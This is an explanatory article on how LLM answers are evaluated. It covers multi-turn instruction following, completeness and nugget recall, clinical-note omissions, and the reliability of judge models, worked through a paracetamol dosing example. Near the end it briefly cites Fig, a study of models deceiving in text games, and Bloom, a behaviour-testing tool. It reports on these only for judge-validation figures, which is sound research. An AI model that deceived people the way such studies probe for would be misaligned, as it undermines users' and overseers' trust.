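GPT-5 nano, a small model, scores far below GPT-5.5 on constraints that apply to single sections but level with it on constraints that apply to the whole text. A ranking based only on whole-text constraints, the kind in IFEval and IFBench, would therefore be a poor guide for someone who wants a structured report. The scores are also closer to the share of constraints satisfied than to the share of documents that satisfy every constraint. The judge model is another source of error, since its F1 against human annotations was 0.73.

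Pairwise comparison is a weak substitute for checking each instruction. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs* (2026) abandoned an existing set of paired answers because the preferred answer sometimes broke a constraint and the rejected one sometimes met them all.

### Earlier turns of a conversation

An instruction in a user's first message should usually still apply to the last reply. Sirdeshmukh, Deshpande and colleagues (2025), in *MultiChallenge*, test this with 273 conversations of up to ten turns, in which the model under test writes only the final reply. The conversations cover four kinds of mistake:

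- dropping an instruction that the user gave at the start
- failing to use a detail that the user mentioned in passing
- editing the wrong version of a text that has gone through several revisions
- abandoning a correct earlier statement because the user seems to doubt it

In one conversation, a user looking for an Italian restaurant mentions that his girlfriend has nut allergies. Later he asks for dessert recipes to make for her at home, without mentioning the allergies again. A model fails if it suggests an almond cake.

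To score the final reply in each conversation, a person writes a yes-or-no question about it, such as whether any of the recipes contain nuts. A judge model can answer this question without reading the conversation. Judges given these questions agreed with experienced human raters 93% of the time, compared with 36% when they were given the whole conversation and no question. Sirdeshmukh and colleagues suggest that a model that would have failed the test itself cannot reliably judge another model's reply.

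The best model at the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, passed 41.4% of the conversations. The researchers had kept only conversations in which at least three of six leading models failed, which partly explains the low scores. A later version for spoken conversation, *Audio MultiChallenge* (2025), has 452 conversations and also tests whether a model notices when speakers correct themselves mid-sentence. Leading models again had substantial weaknesses.

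In MultiChallenge, the conversation up to the final reply is fixed. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) instead tests what happens when a user reveals a task gradually. The researchers split prompts from existing benchmarks, such as programming tasks and school maths problems, into short pieces. A simulated user then reveals at most one piece per turn. One conversation opens by asking how long Jay will take to get ready for a snowball fight. Later messages add that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, needs 60 and loses two every 15 minutes.

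The 15 models averaged 90% when they received the whole task at once and 65% when they received it in pieces over several turns. In a control, the models received all the pieces together as a list, which separates the effect of the turns from the effect of the new wording.

Laban and colleagues simulated conversations repeatedly, which let them divide the drop into two parts. A model's best-case performance fell only slightly, but the gap between its best and worst conversations grew much wider. The models often answered too early, filled in missing details with assumptions and then kept relying on that first attempt. In the paracetamol conversation, a model might assume 500 mg tablets and stick to "six a day" after the user says hers contain 1 g.

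The simulation probably understates the problem, because its user always supplies every detail in the end and rarely wanders off the subject. The simulation also counts a conversation as a success as soon as any of the model's attempts is correct.

Newer studies suggest that the gap persists but is not a fixed limit on what models can do. In May 2026, Chen, Wu and Leskovec wrote in *Found in Conversation* that even leading models still showed it. They trained small models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, to respond to a gradually revealed task as they would if they had all the details from the start. The models then reached 92% to 100% of their performance on complete prompts. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) attributes the drop to models misunderstanding what the user wants, and reports that adding a second model to restate the user's messages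 as explicit instructions reduces the drop significantly. Both results fit the finding that best-case performance barely fell, so a low score on such a test does not show that the model cannot do the task.

### The user's circumstances

The ignored 3 g limit is an easy case because the user states it in the same message as her question. Evaluators can make it harder by putting the limit several messages earlier. Either way, a directional expectation test shows whether the answer changes with the limit. If the answer is eight tablets whatever limit the doctor has set, it doesn't take account of the user's circumstances. Checking the number is safer than checking whether the answer mentions the doctor, since an answer can mention the 3 g limit and still allow eight tablets.

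A paired design also works for facts that the user omits, such as the tablet strength. Asking for the strength is helpful when it is missing but annoys a user who has just given it. Laban and colleagues sort replies into seven types, including requests for clarification, hedged replies and attempts at an answer. With the same labels, an evaluator could count how often a model asks before it answers.

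The group-chat benchmark that Hu and colleagues published in November 2026 tests whether an assistant uses facts that it can recall. It uses 50 real group chats with about 80,000 messages. The researchers had a model answer each request with and without the chat history, and kept only the requests for which the history materially improved the answer. Requests that need no memory therefore do not dilute the score.

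The best memory system did better than the full chat at answering direct questions but much worse at helping with open-ended requests (see the section on scoring free-form answers). Because those two scores come from different prompts, Hu and colleagues also tested 497 facts in both ways, once with a direct question and once with a request that depended on the fact. With memory systems, the assistant recalled the fact when asked but failed to use it for the request in 21% to 27% of cases, compared with 11% to 16% with the full chat.

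In 36% of the cases where memory systems left a fact unused, the model never saw the fact because the system had not retrieved it. In the other 64%, the fact was in the model's input but the reply did not reflect it. Both failures were more common when the request shared few words with the stored fact. For example, "What limit did my doctor set?" refers almost directly to the stored fact, while "Plan my doses for tomorrow" depends on it without mentioning it. An evaluator who asked only questions like the first would overestimate how safe the assistant is.

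Requests that depend on a changed fact are even harder. With the full chat, GPT-5.6 Terra scored 0.505 on requests that depended on one fact and 0.435 on requests that depended on several. Its score fell to 0.303 when the group had revised something, such as a departure date, and nothing in the request indicated the change. A comparable test for the paracetamol user would have her doctor lower the limit halfway through the conversation.

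The judge model agreed with the majority of three annotators on 89.3% of the rubric verdicts, about as often as the annotators agreed with one another (89.8%). Its mistakes tended to lower the scores.

### When the context is wrong or asks for too much

Fitting the context is not always what a good answer should do. Suppose a leaflet misprints the daily maximum as ten tablets, and the prompt tells the model to use only the leaflet. The table applies the strict grounding rule from FACTS and a check against the NHS page to three possible answers:

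| Answer | Strict grounding | Factual accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| "You can take up to ten tablets a day." | Pass | Fail |
| "You can take up to eight tablets a day." | Fail | Pass |
| "The leaflet says ten, but the NHS maximum is eight." | Fail | Pass |

Only the first answer passes the grounding check, although it is the only dangerous one. The third answer is the most useful, because it reports what the leaflet says and warns the user about the error. It fails because it includes the NHS maximum, which is not in the leaflet, and a single unsupported claim fails an answer.

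Human raters often work under the same rule. Malin, Kalganova and Boulgouris (2025), in *Faithfulness metric fusion*, told their raters to treat reference answers as true even if they were out of date, and not to use outside knowledge to approve an answer that departed from the reference. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* also counts only the document's version as correct in its questions with altered texts. This rule is reasonable when the aim is to measure only fit with a source, because raters who corrected the source would be mixing two criteria. But evaluators should not then present the result as a measure of how trustworthy an answer is. For documents that may contain errors, they could use two conditions, one for reporting the document correctly and one for pointing out the mistake.

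The group-chat benchmark, by contrast, penalises replies that rely on outdated messages. A model that repeats whatever the context contains could therefore do well on documents with errors and badly on conversations where later messages revise earlier ones.

Following an instruction can also make an answer worse. Pyatkin and colleagues describe a request for a tiramisu recipe that uses no word more than once. Many models write a usable recipe but break the constraint, while models trained on such constraints tend to meet it but write a worse recipe. IFBench's program scores the answer that meets the constraint higher, though a person who wants to cook would prefer the usable recipe. Pyatkin and colleagues suggest adding a general quality score to the training reward to balance the two aims.

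The stakes are higher if the paracetamol user writes, "Just give me the number, and don't mention other medicines." A program that searches for forbidden words would reward an answer that omits the overdose warning. A rubric like the one in the section on free-form answers would deduct 7 points for the omission. Both graders work as designed, but a model can't satisfy both.

Evaluators can settle some conflicts between requirements by ranking them in advance. *Jais 2* (2026), which presents a family of models for Arabic, does this in its version of IFEval. An answer that is incoherent or in the wrong language scores zero, however many explicit instructions it follows. The same rule could make a safety warning compulsory, but someone would still have to decide which warnings justify overriding the user, since some users, such as pharmacists, have good reason to ask for only a number.

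A model could also compromise by giving the number, saying that it has left out a safety point at the user's request, and suggesting that she ask a pharmacist about it. This reply would pass the word search but fail a rubric that requires the warning itself, so evaluators need to decide before scoring whether it is good enough.

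## Completeness

The paracetamol answer does not warn that other medicines contain the same drug. A scorer who checks its four claims one by one will miss this fault because "an omission leaves no text to point at" (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*). Evaluators therefore have to list the facts a good answer contains before they can look for what is missing. They can then use the list to calculate recall.

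Readers can overlook omissions. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), ten experts reviewed a model's answers to questions about academic papers, and all ten came across some form of incomplete answer. According to the study, a subtle omission can do as much harm as a major one because the answer still looks informative enough.

### Deciding what belongs in the answer

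No answer can include everything that is true about paracetamol, so evaluators need a rule for what an answer may leave out. *HealMed* (2026), a test of medical answers, gives 5 out of 5 to an answer that omits details from the reference answer, provided the question doesn't require them. *Rubricon* (2026) instructs a judge model not to list a caveat as missing if it concerns a situation the user gave no sign of, but to count relevant contraindications and safety considerations. The warning about other medicines fits both descriptions, since the user mentioned no other medicine but could overdose by taking one. Writing a list before anyone sees an answer settles such cases.

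Evaluators can get the list of points an answer should cover from several sources. Experts know which omissions are dangerous, which is why OpenAI had physicians write the rubrics for HealthBench. But their time is expensive, and text that experts wrote for another purpose is a poor substitute. Fox and colleagues compared 98 clinicians' notes with transcripts of the consultations and found at least one material discrepancy in every note. In one of the two collections, 56% of the discrepancies were missing facts. Clinicians may have left some of these out deliberately, since a good note can be short.

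Retrieved documents can supply key facts for almost any question, but gaps and errors in the search carry over into the list of facts. *FreshStack* (2025) instead uses GPT-4o to extract the key facts from existing questions and answers on Stack Overflow, a forum for programmers. This saves experts' time but covers only questions that somebody has already answered.

The prompt itself can supply a list of subtopics. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) divides a request about the social impact of sport into nine subtopics, including athletes' pay and advances in equipment. One model drafted the subtopics, a stronger one refined them and people edited the result. Comparing an answer with the list shows whether it has covered the whole request. However, users often don't know what they need to ask. The paracetamol prompt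 doesn't mention other medicines, so a list based only on its wording could easily omit the warning.

The last source is other answers to the same prompt. The pyramid method, which *CoverageBench* (2026) describes, weights each piece of content by how many human-written summaries include it. Pooling models' answers is cheaper and can turn up facts that the evaluators had not thought of. But a fact that every model leaves out will never get onto the list, and those are the omissions that evaluators most need to find. (Recall at K takes only a target number of claims from other answers, so it can't show which facts are missing.)

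### From nuggets to AutoNuggetizer

Researchers in information retrieval call reference facts "nuggets". The term comes from a 2003 pilot study at NIST, which Voorhees describes in *Evaluating Answers to Definition Questions*. Eight systems answered 25 questions such as "Who is Christopher Reeve?" An assessor then read all the answers and a definition by the person who wrote the question, and listed the facts. Each fact had to be specific enough for a yes-or-no decision on whether an answer contained it.

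The assessor also marked some facts as vital, meaning a good answer had to include them. For Reeve, these were his acting career, his accident and his treatment. His autobiography was on the list but not vital, so mentioning it did not raise or lower an answer's score. When a second assessor repeated the work, the ranking of the eight systems stayed the same except for two with nearly equal scores.

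NIST then adopted the method for its Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), an annual evaluation of search technology. AutoNuggetizer automated it for TREC 2024, in which systems searched 113 million web passages and wrote answers of up to 400 words to 301 queries from Bing users. It has three steps, all carried out by GPT-4o:

1. Read the relevant passages in batches and build a list of up to 30 short facts.
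2. Label each fact "vital" or "okay" (useful but not essential). The 20 most important stay on the list.
3. Decide whether the answer supports each fact fully, partly or not at all.

*Initial Nugget Evaluation Results for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Pradeep, Thakur and colleagues, 2024) lists several ways to turn these labels into a score. A fully supported fact earns 1 point, and a partially supported fact earns half a point, or nothing under strict scoring. The main score is strict and counts only the vital facts. A weighted version also counts the "okay" facts, at half weight.

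They print the labels for one answer, about the role of African rulers in the transatlantic slave trade. GPT-4o labelled it using a fully automatic list of 15 facts, and a NIST assessor labelled it using a list of 18 that a model had drafted and people had edited. The labels give these scores:

| Score | Automatic list, GPT-4o | Edited list, human assessor |
|---|---|---|
| Vital facts, strict (main score) | 4/9 = 0.44 | 1/6 = 0.17 |
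| Vital facts, half credit for partial support | 5.5/9 = 0.61 | 1/6 = 0.17 |
| All facts, strict | 6/15 = 0.40 | 5/18 = 0.28 |
| Weighted, half credit for partial support | 7.5/12 = 0.63 | 3/12 = 0.25 |

The same answer therefore scores from 0.17 to 0.63. Part of the difference comes from the lists. The automatic list has nine vital facts and the edited list has six, and some facts are vital on one but only "okay" on the other. The rest comes from the labels. The answer mentions captives being taken to the coast for sale, and GPT-4o gave full credit for the fact that rulers "transported captives to coastal slave forts", while the human assessor gave none.

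Such differences partly cancel out over many queries. *The Great Nugget Recall* (Pradeep, Campos and colleagues, 2025) compares system rankings using 45 sets of answers and 56 queries. It uses Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. The fully automatic ranking had a tau of 0.89 with the ranking from edited lists and human labels, so the two put about 94% of the pairs of systems in the same order. With lists that people had written from scratch, tau was 0.73. For individual queries, tau with edited lists averaged only 0.49, which means about 75% of pairs were in the same order. AutoNuggetizer is therefore useful for comparing systems but much less useful for finding out why a system failed on a particular question.

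When people edited the lists but left the labelling to GPT-4o, the average for individual queries rose from 0.49 to 0.66. Editing a list took an assessor about an hour per query, compared with 2.5 hours for writing one from scratch. People can then reuse the list for every system, whereas reading each new answer takes more of their time.

GPT-4o was also somewhat stricter than the assessors. On the edited lists, it rated 27% of the facts as fully supported and 19% as partially supported, compared with 36% and 7% for the assessors. The main score gives no credit for partial support, so replacing the assessors with GPT-4o lowers the score even if the answers and lists stay the same.

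### Three ways to find the missing facts

A short list of nuggets may leave out details that an evaluator wants to test. Dejl, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation*, start from a set of background texts and let the number of facts vary. They compare three methods, which all produce a set of facts that the answer covers and a set that it misses. The score is:

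score = covered facts ÷ (covered facts + missing facts)

The first method builds an entailment graph. A model splits the answer and the background texts into atomic claims and discards background claims barely related to the question. It then compares the claims in pairs and draws an arrow from each claim to any claim it implies. A background claim counts as covered if a path of arrows leads to it from a claim in the answer. The graph also shows the smallest set of additions that would make the answer complete, because adding a specific claim covers any general claims that follow from it.

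The entailment graph needs many comparisons, for example 2,360 when the answer has 10 claims and the background texts have 40. The model compares each pair of claims without the surrounding text, so it can misjudge claims that depend on context.

In the second method, a model writes questions about the facts in all the texts, such as "What is the maximum daily dose?" It answers each question once from the evaluated answer and once from each background text, using one text at a time. It then compares only answers to the same question. If the leaflet gives a daily maximum and the evaluated answer gives none, that fact is missing.

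In the third, direct method, a model receives the question, the background texts and the answer in a single prompt, and lists which facts the answer covers and which it misses.

Dejl and colleagues tested the methods with five open models on two datasets in which the background texts contradict each other. The first has 1,200 responses, each labelled by humans as reflecting both of two texts, only one or neither. A method is right if its score is exactly 1 for both, between 0 and 1 for only one, and 0 for neither. Similar rules apply to the second dataset, which has 500 synthetic examples.

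The direct method did best, with an average match rate of 0.85 using Llama 4. The question-and-answer method reached 0.81 at best, with gpt-oss-20b, and the entailment graph was less reliable than either. But the direct method's results depended much more on the choice of model, with a standard deviation across the five models of 0.044, compared with 0.009 for the question-and-answer method. The direct method also handled long texts containing irrelevant material less well, and on the second dataset the question-and-answer method scored significantly higher with three of the five models.

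The direct method probably succeeds partly because the model processes everything at once and can interpret each fact in context. A longer procedure can also introduce a mistake at every step. However, the direct method gives evaluators less to inspect when they doubt a score. It produces only two lists, while the question-and-answer method shows which question the answer failed to address and what information each source gave on it.

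The tests are also fairly easy in one respect, because missing one side of a contradiction is a large omission. A method that detects it may not detect one missing dose among 20 other facts. The match rates also don't show how accurate the scores between 0 and 1 are. On 500 questions from a Reddit forum, both methods ranked gpt-oss-120b as the most complete of five models, but the question-and-answer method gave it 0.71 and the direct method gave it 0.83, so scores from different methods are not comparable.

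All three methods treat the background texts as correct. If one of them contains a falsehood, a model loses points for leaving it out.

### Giving important facts more weight

Plain recall counts every reference fact equally. The paracetamol answer gets 25% for giving only the gap between doses. An answer that gave only the limit of six tablets would get the same score, although it would be much more useful to this user.

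Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, have a judge model rate each fact from 1 to 5 for relevance (how directly it helps answer the question) and for salience (how central it is to the topic). They convert each rating to a scale from 0 to 1 by subtracting 1 and dividing by 4. In the simplest version, a fact's weight is the sum of the two results:

weight = (relevance − 1) ÷ 4 + (salience − 1) ÷ 4

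weighted recall = total weight of the covered facts ÷ total weight of all reference facts

Here are the weights for the paracetamol list, with invented ratings:

| Reference fact | Relevance | Salience | Weight | In the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No more than six tablets in 24 hours | 5 | 5 | 2.00 | No |
| No other medicine with paracetamol | 4 | 5 | 1.75 | No |
| One or two tablets per dose | 5 | 4 | 1.75 | No |
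| At least four hours between doses | 4 | 3 | 1.25 | Yes |

The weights add up to 6.75, so the answer's weighted recall is 1.25/6.75, or 19%. An answer with only the six-tablet limit would get 2/6.75, or 30%. The gap is modest because the formula gives a fact with two ratings of 5 only twice the weight of a fact with two ratings of 3. A few useful details can therefore outweigh a warning that prevents an overdose. Evaluators who consider a fact indispensable should make it compulsory rather than rely on its weight.

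The ratings may also be unreliable. Fox and colleagues had two leading models grade the importance of the same clinical details, and the models agreed barely more often than chance (a kappa of 0.18). With a written rubric for importance, kappa was 0.66, but that comparison used a different pair of models and a larger set of details.

Jafari and colleagues conclude that current models do much better on precision than on recall. Their own results support this only in part. They tested six models on three sets of prompts, and precision was higher than recall for all six on biographies and on a mixed set called LongForm. On LongFact, recall was higher for three of the six (all figures in per cent):

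| Model | Precision on LongFact | Recall on LongFact |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35.9 | 30.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 34.4 | 31.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.5 | 34.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 35.5 | 37.9 |
| GPT-4o mini | 38.6 | 42.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 28.6 | 44.4 |

Comparing precision and recall directly doesn't mean much, because each depends on a different decision by the evaluators. A longer list of reference facts tends to lower recall, and a narrower choice of evidence lowers precision. Llama-3.1-8B had a precision of only 8% on biographies in this study, compared with 35% when Amatya and colleagues checked its biographies with web search. Most of the failed claims were unsupported by the retrieved evidence rather than contradicted by it. The six models are also small or old, so the figures are weak evidence about the leading models of late 2026.

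The LongFact lists contain 7.4 reference facts on average. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite made about 60 claims per answer and GPT-4o mini about 38, but Gemini's recall was less than 2 points higher and its precision was 10 points lower.

### Covering the essentials without a contradiction

FACTS Multimodal, Google's test of how well models answer questions about images, combines completeness and accuracy in one verdict. For each of about 1,500 questions, people listed the relevant facts and marked some as essential. One judge checks whether the answer covers the essential facts. A second checks whether anything in the answer contradicts any listed fact, common knowledge or the image. An answer must pass both checks.

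In one example, the user asks what a locomotive is and when it was introduced. The model identifies the locomotive correctly but gives the wrong year, so it covers one of the two essential facts and contradicts the other. The mistake counts as two failures, though one would be enough to fail the answer.

The figures for Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 given earlier show that the two models passed nearly equally often. Subtracting the share that passed both checks from the share that passed each one shows how differently they failed (in per cent of answers):

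| Outcome | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Passes both checks | 46.1 | 44.1 |
| Covers the essential facts but contradicts something | 22.3 | 15.8 |
| Contradicts nothing but misses essential facts | 11.2 | 20.6 |
| Fails both checks | 20.4 | 19.5 |

Cheng and colleagues describe the Gemini family as oriented towards recall and the GPT models towards precision. This holds for all three Gemini models tested and for the four models with GPT in their name. Like the Gemini models, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini passed the coverage check more often than the contradiction check, so the difference is not simply between companies.

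Both judges make many mistakes. Compared with human labels, the coverage judge had a macro-F1 of 72.3 and the contradiction judge 78.2. The coverage judge was too strict and passed only 64% of the answers that people considered sufficiently complete. The published error rates imply that people would have passed about 56% of the validation answers and the judge about 44%, so the coverage scores are probably too low. The contradiction judge caught 78% of the answers with a contradiction, but over a third of the answers it flagged had none. With errors of this size, a difference of 2 points between two models is weak evidence that one is better.

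An answer can also pass the test without including every "essential" fact. In the validation, the threshold for coverage was half of the essential facts. Under such a rule, an answer to the paracetamol question could omit the overdose warning and still pass by including the other three reference facts.

### What stops padding from winning

Recall never falls when an answer gets longer. Voorhees noted that if recall were the only measure, a system could get a perfect score on every question by returning its entire document collection. In the first results from AutoNuggetizer, longer answers tended to contain more vital facts, even with a 400-word limit. Answers of the same length still varied widely in how many they contained, so a good system can be both brief and complete.

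Voorhees's solution was to charge for length. Each fact on the list that an answer contains, vital or not, earns it an allowance of 100 characters, not counting spaces. An answer within its allowance has a precision of 1. For a longer one, precision is the allowance divided by the length. The final score combines this precision (P) with recall of the vital facts (R), and gives recall five times the importance:

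F = 26 × P × R ÷ (25 × P + R)

The next table shows the formula's results for two invented answers to the paracetamol question, with all four reference facts treated as vital. The last column gives the result if recall and precision count equally.

| Answer | Facts | Length | R | P | F, recall five times as important | F, equal importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 3 of 4 | 300 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.86 |
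| Padded | 4 of 4 | 4,000 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.74 | 0.18 |

When recall is weighted heavily, an answer of 4,000 characters scores almost as well as one of 300, but the longer answer scores far lower when recall and precision are weighted equally. The weighting also affected the results of the 2003 pilot. When Voorhees reduced the weight on recall, a system that averaged 165 characters per answer moved from fourth place to first, and the system with the longest answers fell from sixth to last. She called the factor of five arbitrary, and evaluators have to choose a value that suits their users.

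A length penalty treats all extra text alike, whether it is an irrelevant history of paracetamol or a helpful explanation. HealthBench's length adjustment has the same weakness. A ban on contradictions, as in FACTS Multimodal, makes padding risky because every additional statement might be wrong, but it does not penalise statements that are true but irrelevant. The main score in *Beyond Relevance* (2026) counts a fact only if the answer cites a document that contains it, but a model can still pad its answer with properly cited facts.

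People don't always prefer the answer with higher recall. *RMIT-ADM+S at TREC RAG 2026* (Zendel, Ran and colleagues, 2026) describes seven systems that the team entered in TREC 2026, which asked for reports of up to 1,024 words. NIST's assessors compared reports from two of these systems. For the first batch of questions, they judged the reports as a whole and preferred those from the system built on GLM-5, an open model, although its automatically scored coverage was lower. For the second batch, they judged with the help of the reference facts and preferred the system built on GPT-5.6 Sol. Its reports averaged 937 words over all the questions, compared with 754 for the GLM-5 system.

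Guiding assessors with a list of facts may have made them value coverage more. But the two batches also contained different questions, only 17 in the first and 25 in the second, which could also explain the reversal. Replacing the assessors with a judge model would not settle how valuable length is, since judge models have their own preference for long answers.

### Omissions in clinical notes

Doctors increasingly use "AI scribes", programs that listen to a consultation and draft the medical note. Fox and colleagues cite three published audits in which omissions made up 54% to 86.3% of all errors in such notes. These are shares of errors, so they don't measure how many notes have something missing.

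A separate audit by the team covers 565 notes that three commercial scribes wrote for 142 consultations. At least one verified failure appeared in 31.3% of the notes, and the largest group of failures was missing or wrong information about allergies and medication. At least 87 notes, or 15%, had a verified omission. The true figure may well be higher, because it is harder to confirm that a missing fact belonged in the note than to confirm that a dose is wrong. Only 6.1% of suspected omissions were verified, compared with 32.2% of suspected wrong doses.

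Companies often check such notes with a judge model that reads the transcript and the note. To test whether judges detect omissions, Fox and colleagues took correct notes and removed, added or altered one fact in each. They measured how often eight versions of a judge scored the flawed note below the correct one. Guessing would give a rate of 0.50. The rates ranged from 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered facts, but only from 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions.

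Asking the judge to check for completeness as well barely helped. With a yes-or-no verdict, it flagged about 40% of the notes with an omission, but also 32% of the perfect notes. Voting over eight attempts and automatically rewriting the prompt did not produce a usable check either. The judge that Fox's company, Composo, uses in production scored 0.52 on omissions.

A judge did better when it first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. One version spread these steps over several prompts and caught 24.6% of the notes with an omission, with false alarms on 2.7% of perfect notes. Another put them all into a single prompt, gave the model more room to reason, and caught 36.9%, with false alarms on 6.2%. Both versions usually failed when the note still mentioned the removed fact elsewhere, for example when the examination findings were gone but the conclusion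 still referred to them.

The direct method of Dejl and colleagues did well, which seems to conflict with these results. But like the single prompt that worked best here, it makes the model list covered and missing facts instead of giving an overall impression. The omissions in their test were also larger, whereas a clinical note may contain 30 important facts and lack only one. The weak results for ordinary judges come mainly from one family of models with reasoning switched off. A judge from the Gemini family caught about 20% of the omissions with under 4% false alarms, though it too was far better at noticing added or altered facts.

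Human review does not reliably catch omissions. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which physicians checked AI-drafted messages to patients that contained deliberate errors. The physicians caught only a quarter to a third of the omissions, and about the same share of the false statements.

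## How reliable the automatic judges are

Many of the scores in the previous sections come from judge models, and some of those judges were often wrong. VeriScore rejected many claims that people considered supported, and the judges in FACTS Multimodal frequently disagreed with human labels. Evaluators find such problems by testing the scoring method itself, which is called meta-evaluation. People label a sample of answers without seeing the judge's verdicts, and the evaluators measure how often the verdicts match the human labels. Someone then reads the disagreements, because they can come from a careless human label or an ambiguous rubric as well as from a mistake by the judge.

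Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) used such a test in *AGENTHABIT* to choose a judge that would classify how AI assistants carry out everyday tasks, for example when they ask the user questions. Three people labelled 17 conversations for 23 types of behaviour, or 391 cases, and 364 of these had a majority label. Of four candidate judges, Qwen3.8-27B matched the majority most often, in 83.5% of the 364 cases. This figure is probably a little too high, because it is the best of four scores on the same sample and excludes the 27 cases without a majority, which were presumably the hardest.

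### Agreement beyond chance

Raw agreement can make a poor judge look good. Suppose a person and a judge each pass 90 of 100 answers and give the same verdict on 90:

| | Judge passes | Judge fails |
|---|---|---|
| Person passes | 85 | 5 |
| Person fails | 5 | 5 |

The judge caught only half of the answers that the person failed. If both had passed 90% of the answers at random, both would have passed 81% (0.9 × 0.9) and both would have failed 1% (0.1 × 0.1), so they would have agreed on 82% by chance. Cohen's kappa measures how far agreement exceeds this level:

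kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Here kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. A judge that passed all 100 answers would also agree with the person on 90, but its kappa would be 0.

Kappa also has a weakness, because it depends on how common bad answers are. Take a judge that passes 95% of good answers and rejects 70% of bad ones. If half of the answers are bad, the judge agrees with people on 82.5% of them and kappa is 0.65. If only 2% are bad, agreement rises to 94.5% but kappa falls to 0.32, even though the judge has not changed. Evaluators should therefore also report the share of good answers the judge passes and the share of bad answers it rejects.

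Kappa also depends on how it is calculated. Song and colleagues report a kappa of 0.83, almost the same as their raw agreement, which implies a chance agreement of only about 4%. Such a low figure would make sense if they pooled the labels for all 23 behaviours, since a random guess from such a long list is rarely right. But the judge always knew which behaviour it was classifying and had only a few labels to choose from, so kappa for a single behaviour would probably be lower.

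Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, compared raw agreement with kappa for 21 judges. On MT-Bench, where people chose the better of two chatbot answers, agreement of about 85% corresponded to a kappa of only about 0.48. They attribute the gap to chance agreement, which they put at roughly one third, but at that rate 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.78. Most of the gap probably arises because the percentages leave out pairs that people called a tie, while kappa apparently includes them, and judges may be bad at recognising ties.

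### How Bloom and Fig tested their judges

Gupta and colleagues, who built Anthropic's behaviour-testing tool Bloom, labelled 40 conversations by hand and had 11 judge models score them. They compared the scores with the labels using a rank correlation, which, like Kendall's tau, is 1 if the judge and the people put the conversations in the same order. Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest correlation, 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 0.75. The team had refined the judge's instructions by studying these two models' mistakes, which probably raised their correlations. With only 40 conversations, part of the difference between the two models may also be due to chance.

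A rank correlation does not measure whether a judge is too strict. If a judge scored every conversation two points lower than people did, the correlation would still be perfect, but fewer conversations would reach Bloom's threshold of 7 out of 10. Gupta and colleagues therefore sorted the scores into low, medium and high, and found that Opus 4.1 agreed best with people on low and high scores. They read the few conversations that one side had rated low and the other high, and found no systematic error. Some were full of technical jargon, and others showed behaviour that could be interpreted either way.

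Some judges may be unable to make fine distinctions on a 10-point scale. *Conversation-as-Data RAG* (2026) describes a 2024 test in which GPT-4's scores separated answers into only three levels of quality, roughly 1–2, 3–5 and 6–10. A threshold of 7 would fall inside the top group. Newer judges may do better, and evaluators can check this by seeing whether people also rate answers scored 8 above those scored 6.

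Judges also differ in how consistently they score the same text. Gupta and colleagues had models score each of 50 conversations five times. The Claude models, especially Sonnet 4, almost never changed a score, while GPT-5's scores varied a lot, particularly without extended reasoning. If a judge's scores vary, evaluators can average several scores per answer.

Fig, the October 2026 study of deception and cooperation in text games, compared an automatic judge's yes-or-no verdicts with people's on whether a model had attempted a behaviour. In newly generated games, the judge agreed with people on 48 of 54 cases (89%), while people agreed with one another on 23 of 29 (79%). In existing games, the figures were 49 of 57 (86%) and 17 of 20 (85%). These samples are too small to show that the judge agrees with people more often than people agree with one another. Gu and colleagues also tried rubrics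 written for each game, which cost more and matched people slightly less often than a general rubric.

A judge can exceed the rate at which people agree with each other, which researchers often call the human ceiling. Suppose two people each give the right verdict on 90% of yes-or-no questions and make their mistakes independently. They will agree with each other 82% of the time, but a perfect judge would agree with each of them 90% of the time. A judge that shared the people's prejudices could score just as well. Once a judge reaches the ceiling, a higher agreement rate is therefore weak evidence of higher quality. To distinguish between judges above the ceiling, evaluators need better labels, for instance from specialists or from raters who discuss their disagreements.

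### The order of the answers

Most research on judge models' biases goes back to *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023). In that study, GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another. But the study also described judges' biases towards answers in a certain position, longer answers and their own answers.

To measure position bias, evaluators show the judge the same two answers in both orders. If the judge picks whichever comes first both times, its verdict depends on the order. Some verdicts would change even if the evaluators sent the same prompt again, so *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) subtracts these random changes. The correction can be large, as Claude Haiku 5.5 changed 9% of its verdicts on one set of prompts when it received identical prompts again.

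After this correction, swapping the answers changed 37% of verdicts by GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21% by GPT-4o, the two judges from 2024. It changed at most 6% of verdicts by each of five judges from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5.

Other recent studies still find strong position bias when judges compare summaries. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) required four judges to pick a winner from each pair. When the order of the summaries was swapped, the judges chose the same position again in 24% (GPT-OSS-120b) to 53% (DeepSeek-V3.1) of pairs. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 chose whichever summary came second in both orders 794 times, and whichever came first only once. Yet Norman and colleagues found only a small position bias in the same model when it compared chatbot answers.

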